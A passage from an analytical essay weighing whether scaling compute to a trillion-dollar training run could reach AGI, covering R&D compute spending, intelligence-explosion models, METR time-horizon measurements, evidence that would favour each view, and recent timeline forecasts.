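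Ideas can also matter by making large runs possible. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that this was the main achievement of research on model design. In very large runs, the adjustments to the parameters can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, and the chips can run out of memory. A fix might save no compute in a small experiment but keep a run on hundreds of thousands of chips from failing. It is therefore hard to test whether compute alone would have been enough with the methods of 2019, since many large runs using them might not have finished.

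Scale-dependence also means that a plateau in spending would slow progress more. Forethought, using an earlier and higher set of Gundlach's figures, compared the actual growth in efficiency between 2017 and 2025 with what would have happened if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have grown 155x instead of 21,400x, doubling every 13 months instead of about every 7. If efficiency grew at that slower rate, 1.9x a year, after budgets levelled off, effective compute would grow about 2.8x a year, including the gains from cheaper chips, compared with the 4.5x estimated earlier. Most of the 155x came from the transformer, so growth could be much slower without another discovery like it.

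### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models such as GPT-4.5. The estimate is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so it relies partly on projections for the end of the year. It also assumes that "multiple years", the reported period for $1 billion of research spending, meant two years.

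Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs also took a minority of research compute spending at two Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts before selling shares. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a carefully planned final run.

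A smaller final training run can be part of a larger research effort. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, since OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from $5 billion to about $9 billion in 2025.

A cluster that can complete a trillion-dollar run in 100 days could instead use that time to train about 700 models, each with as much compute as Grok 4, or about 17,000 with as much as GPT-4. The single run is the better choice if AGI needs only a larger version of what exists, but if it needs a new method, hundreds of large experiments seem more likely to find it. A developer could do both, since a 100-day run takes only about 7% of the cluster's four-year life.

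The experiments would have to be fairly large, because a method's results can change with scale. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests could also lead a developer to reject a method it will need for larger models. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, although the same idea became very important for larger models.

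Large experiments also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought observes that if the transformer hadn't been invented yet, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. This partly answers Sutskever's point about the transformer, because a developer with a huge cluster can use ordinary judgement to find a breakthrough that someone with 64 chips might find only with unusually good judgement.

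### Automating the research

The most ambitious version of this argument is that AI systems will run the experiments themselves. The usual model of what happens next relates the efficiency of AI software to the total research effort so far:

efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling efficiency also doubles the amount of research they do each month. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is 1.2, the systems work 2.3 times as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes only 87% as long. Progress keeps accelerating, which people call a software intelligence explosion. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and growth slows.

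Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI thinks they contain two errors that push in opposite directions. The estimates assume that software has been improving 3x a year, and if the true figure is closer to 10x, research has been more productive than they suggest. But they also count gains from larger training runs as gains from research, and those would disappear if compute stayed fixed. The post concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author previously thought, but still possible, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%.

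Forethought is less sure that scale-dependence points towards slower progress. If each new level of compute makes different improvements possible, past progress is a poor guide to how many improvements remain. Systems that started automated research after a large increase in compute might find many methods that would not have worked with less compute.

Data could be the next obstacle, because AI systems might need millions of recorded examples of each kind of job before they could do it, and collecting those could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this objection and concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion without stopping it. Some work on data also looks easy to automate. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that an automated researcher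 could test many improvements to training data by training small models on different collections and comparing the results. This method could help choose text for pretraining, but it can't create missing records of how people do their jobs, such as how a good manager handles a difficult year.

Most of this debate is about whether progress would accelerate with compute held constant, which is a stricter test than the case for a trillion-dollar run has to pass. The engineer who expects such a cluster to lead to AGI through research can allow for both more chips and more automated researchers. If the largest gains depend on scale, there is less reason to expect an explosion on fixed hardware but more reason to build the cluster, where new methods would be easier to find and worth more once found. Her forecast would then also depend more on spending, because AI systems would have to take over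 much of the research while developers can still afford to keep enlarging their training runs and experiments.

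## What results would count for or against

A new model may score higher because of more training compute, better methods or longer thinking, so most such results fit every position. This table lists results that would be much more likely under one position than under the others.

| Result | What it would support | Seen so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more pretraining brings large, broad gains when both models get the same later training | Compute alone is enough | Only in small open models, where the gains shrank |
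| Models improve as fast on tasks nobody trained them for as on tasks developers chose | Scaling with ordinary progress is enough | Not clearly |
| Larger models get better at a job over several weeks, without a new training method | Scaling is enough; if it takes a new method, the critics are right | No, and no standard test exists |
| Success at 99% reliability improves as fast as success at 50% | Scaling is enough | Not measured |
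| Ability rises as fast as before while compute grows more slowly | Methods matter more than compute, so a spending plateau need not prevent AGI | Partly, in 2025 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute falls as budgets grow | Spending stops before AGI | No, it seems to have risen in 2026 |
| AI systems speed up the search for new methods | Compute is enough because it speeds up research | Partly, at one company |

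### A larger run with the same later training

The nearest public example is Meta's Llama 3.1, which came in three sizes trained on the same text. Epoch AI gives the 8-billion-parameter model an ECI score of 115, the 70-billion model 125 and the 405-billion model 129. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters took nearly nine times as much compute and added 10 points, or about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion took nearly six times as much compute and added 3.5 points, or about 4.6 per tenfold increase.

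The decline is uncertain because the 90% intervals for the two larger models overlap. Meta also didn't give the larger models more text, so a better-balanced run would probably have gained more. If these rates applied to Grok 4, which scores 147, a trillion-dollar run with the same methods would reach about 160 at the lower rate and 178 at the higher one. GPT-6 Astra already scores 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At the lower rate, 700 times more compute would therefore have achieved less than about a year of combined progress in compute and methods. This is a long extrapolation from small models, but it counts against the claim that compute alone is enough.

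Further training of an existing model can raise its score as much as a large increase in compute. DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, came out less than a month after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher.

### What the two main trends can show

The top ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. At the Llama rates, growing training compute 5x a year would by itself add 3 to 8 points a year, so compute could account for very roughly a quarter to a half of the recent trend.

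Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, two straight lines did best, one for models without reasoning training and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But the fit can't isolate the effect of training compute. It also can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, thinking time and written reasoning, because developers increased all three within the same few months.

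METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The horizon was 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

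The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

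Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's chart therefore overstates some of the early progress and understates some of the later progress.

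Forbidding written reasoning removes the effect of longer thinking. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier study using the same tasks had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Better answers without written reasoning must come from the trained model, so longer thinking can't explain all of the progress. But the result doesn't show whether the improvement came from more training or better training.

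### Unfamiliar tasks, reliability and learning on the job

The exception in Epoch AI's comparison was WeirdML V2, a set of programming problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on it continued at its old rate. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work, which may explain the lack of a speedup. This is some evidence that the recent extra gains are narrow, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML V2 results.

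Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's tests in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as much longer and more open-ended. Exponential growth continued for some abilities. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are a better test of Amodei's expectation that reinforcement learning will generalise than another coding benchmark. A single poor result only provides a baseline, and a rapid rise on these tasks over the next two years would support his view.

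Reliability is harder to test. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The formula from Sinha and colleagues, which assumes that a model is equally likely to fail at every step, can be used to roughly estimate it. Under that formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. The published 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview is 4 hours, close to the formula's prediction.

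However, failures seem to cluster in particular tasks rather than occur at random. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. To succeed 99% of the time on these tasks, it would need to gain the skills required for those it always failed, as well as make fewer mistakes. The 50% and 80% horizons have moved together, so METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast, but nobody has checked whether it does.

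Models complete much shorter tasks inside companies than METR's benchmark horizons suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that models complete real research tasks of about 9 minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, with 80% success. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers know nothing about a project beforehand, whereas an expert who works on it every day might finish in a tenth of the time. Researchers may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, forecasts shouldn't treat METR's horizons as measurements of ordinary work.

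METR's self-contained tasks can't test learning on the job, because a model never has to use what it learned the week before. A fair test might give one copy of a model the same job for six weeks, then compare it with a fresh copy that receives only the first copy's notes. People could do the same job for comparison. If larger models improved over the six weeks without a change in method, the strongest remaining objection to scaling would fail. If they improved only after developers let them change their own parameters, critics would be right to say that scaling had needed a new method.

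### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how a slowdown in compute would affect time horizons. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation describes how quickly algorithms improve. They improve faster with more experimental compute, E, but a positive β makes each proportional improvement harder to find than the last. λ determines how much it helps to run more experiments.

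If training and experimental compute both grow at a steady rate, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025, which implies that time horizon is a power law in compute. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

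Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. In both families, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a similar slope. They estimated that slope at about 0.45, which means ten times more compute with fixed methods lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold. A 700-fold increase would lengthen it about 20-fold, which would raise GPT-5's horizon to about 45 hours, or just over a working week. That gain is far larger than the 2.7-fold increase implied by loss alone, but 45 hours is still well short of the months-long projects that many remote jobs involve.

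The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with extending the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress has to happen after 2028. In a harsher slowdown, where budgets stopped rising and compute grew only 1.49x a year, the horizon would double about every 21 months instead of every 7, because OpenAI's compute and horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. The small models also showed some sign that returns fall as compute grows, and allowing for that raises the delay for one-week tasks to 7 years.

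The model assumes that compute, rather than the number of human or AI researchers, limits the discovery of algorithms, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. If the model also included human researchers, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AI systems that do research could change the result much more.

The assumption of steady growth now looks doubtful too. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, although the published trend in training compute has not sped up. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted less precisely that limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons somewhat and that more work on algorithms would partly offset this.

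Progress in 2025 was a small test of how much larger training runs matter. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) says that the year's large gains on mathematics, science and expert questions came mostly without larger training runs. That favours methods over raw size, but spending on experiments, reinforcement learning and use of finished models was still rising. A real test would need all of that spending to slow for at least a year or two, long enough for models already in development to come out.

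Revenue so far suggests that spending will not end early. On the figures given earlier, Anthropic was earning roughly $1.60 for each dollar it spent on compute in mid-2026. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose 3.5-fold in about the first eight months of 2026, faster than either company's compute spending was growing. But the $1.60 is an average that includes sales of models that were cheap to train, and investors need to know how much revenue the next tenfold increase in compute will bring in. If revenue per dollar of compute fell for two model generations in a row, that would be a much better warning than one bad quarter.

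### How far one result should move an estimate

The earlier log-uniform calculation gave a 33% chance that a trillion-dollar run with ordinary progress would be enough, after allowing a 40% chance that no amount of compute is. Suppose a developer now trains two models that differ only in having tenfold more pretraining, and the larger one improves greatly on work neither was trained for. Someone might expect that result with 60% probability if the run will be enough and 30% if it won't. These likelihoods are invented for illustration. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

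(0.33 × 0.6) / (0.33 × 0.6 + 0.67 × 0.3) ≈ 50%.

If the larger model doesn't improve much, the likelihoods are 40% and 70%, and the estimate falls to 22%.

One disappointing model should count only slightly against the view that scaling is enough, because poor training, high prices or a strong rival could spoil a launch whether or not that view is right. If the chance of a disappointing model is 30% when scaling is enough and 40% when it isn't, seeing one lowers the estimated probability that scaling is enough from 33% to 27%. GPT-4.5, the usual example of a disappointing model, scored 8 points above the last version of GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but o1, which was released earlier, scored higher than GPT-4.5.

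A score of 98% on a nearly solved benchmark should hardly change the estimate of whether scaling is enough to reach AGI, because such a score is likely either way. A slightly better model and a much better one would both score near the maximum.

Correlated evidence is easy to count twice. Suppose the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is 80% likely if a trillion-dollar run will be enough to reach AGI and 60% likely if it won't. Seeing that rise would raise the estimate that the run will be enough from 33% to 40%. Treating METR's time-horizon trend as separate evidence of the same strength would raise it to 47%, but most of that second increase would be a mistake because both measures draw heavily on programming and other work that software can score.

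Company statements often can't justify a large change in one's view because outsiders can't check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is stronger evidence than a press release because METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included.

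METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Compute could still have contributed a great deal to Anthropic's progress both before and after October 2025, as long as it grew at about the same rate in both periods.

Compute for experiments may also have mattered more than METR's estimate suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

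labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, AI that doubles the effective research workforce speeds up progress 1.46-fold, and doubling research compute as well doubles the speed of progress. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more compute as its researchers became more productive, and that counting the added compute separately reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. If he is right, the result is weaker evidence for a software explosion on fixed hardware, but it still supports using a larger cluster for research.

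### Forecasts and their record

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group known for the 2025 scenario AI 2027, sharply revised their forecasts after METR's assessment. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work without it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That capability is at least as demanding as AGI in the sense used here.

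These dates are too early for a trillion-dollar cluster to be built, so the forecast assumes that much smaller ones are enough. In the group's model, each milestone requires a certain amount of effective compute, and automated research speeds up the part that comes from better algorithms. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that time horizons are a poor guide to how much effective compute a milestone needs, because it is unclear what horizon full automation of coding would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

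Other forecasts are later. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a response to the same evidence, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The 2023 survey's median of 2047 was for a stricter standard, and the researchers answered before reasoning models existed. Respondents to such a survey make different assumptions about compute, so the median can't show whether they thought the trillion-dollar run would fail or never happen.

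Recent forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. They also expected progress to slow as training compute and staff grew more slowly, until automation made up for it. By November, however, the speed of progress had surprised them. METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, and the fastest of Lifland and Kokotajlo's August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large so soon.

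Extending a trend has failed too. METR's original paper illustrated the method with o1's 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, the horizon would have been a little over three hours by May 2026, when METR reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had enlarged its task set in the meantime, but the forecast was still much too low.

A forecast can depend as much on the forecaster's judgement of what capability is needed as on the trend in capability. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) made their median dates for automated coding more than a year earlier, with Kokotajlo's moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the 80% horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone makes the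 date about six months earlier.
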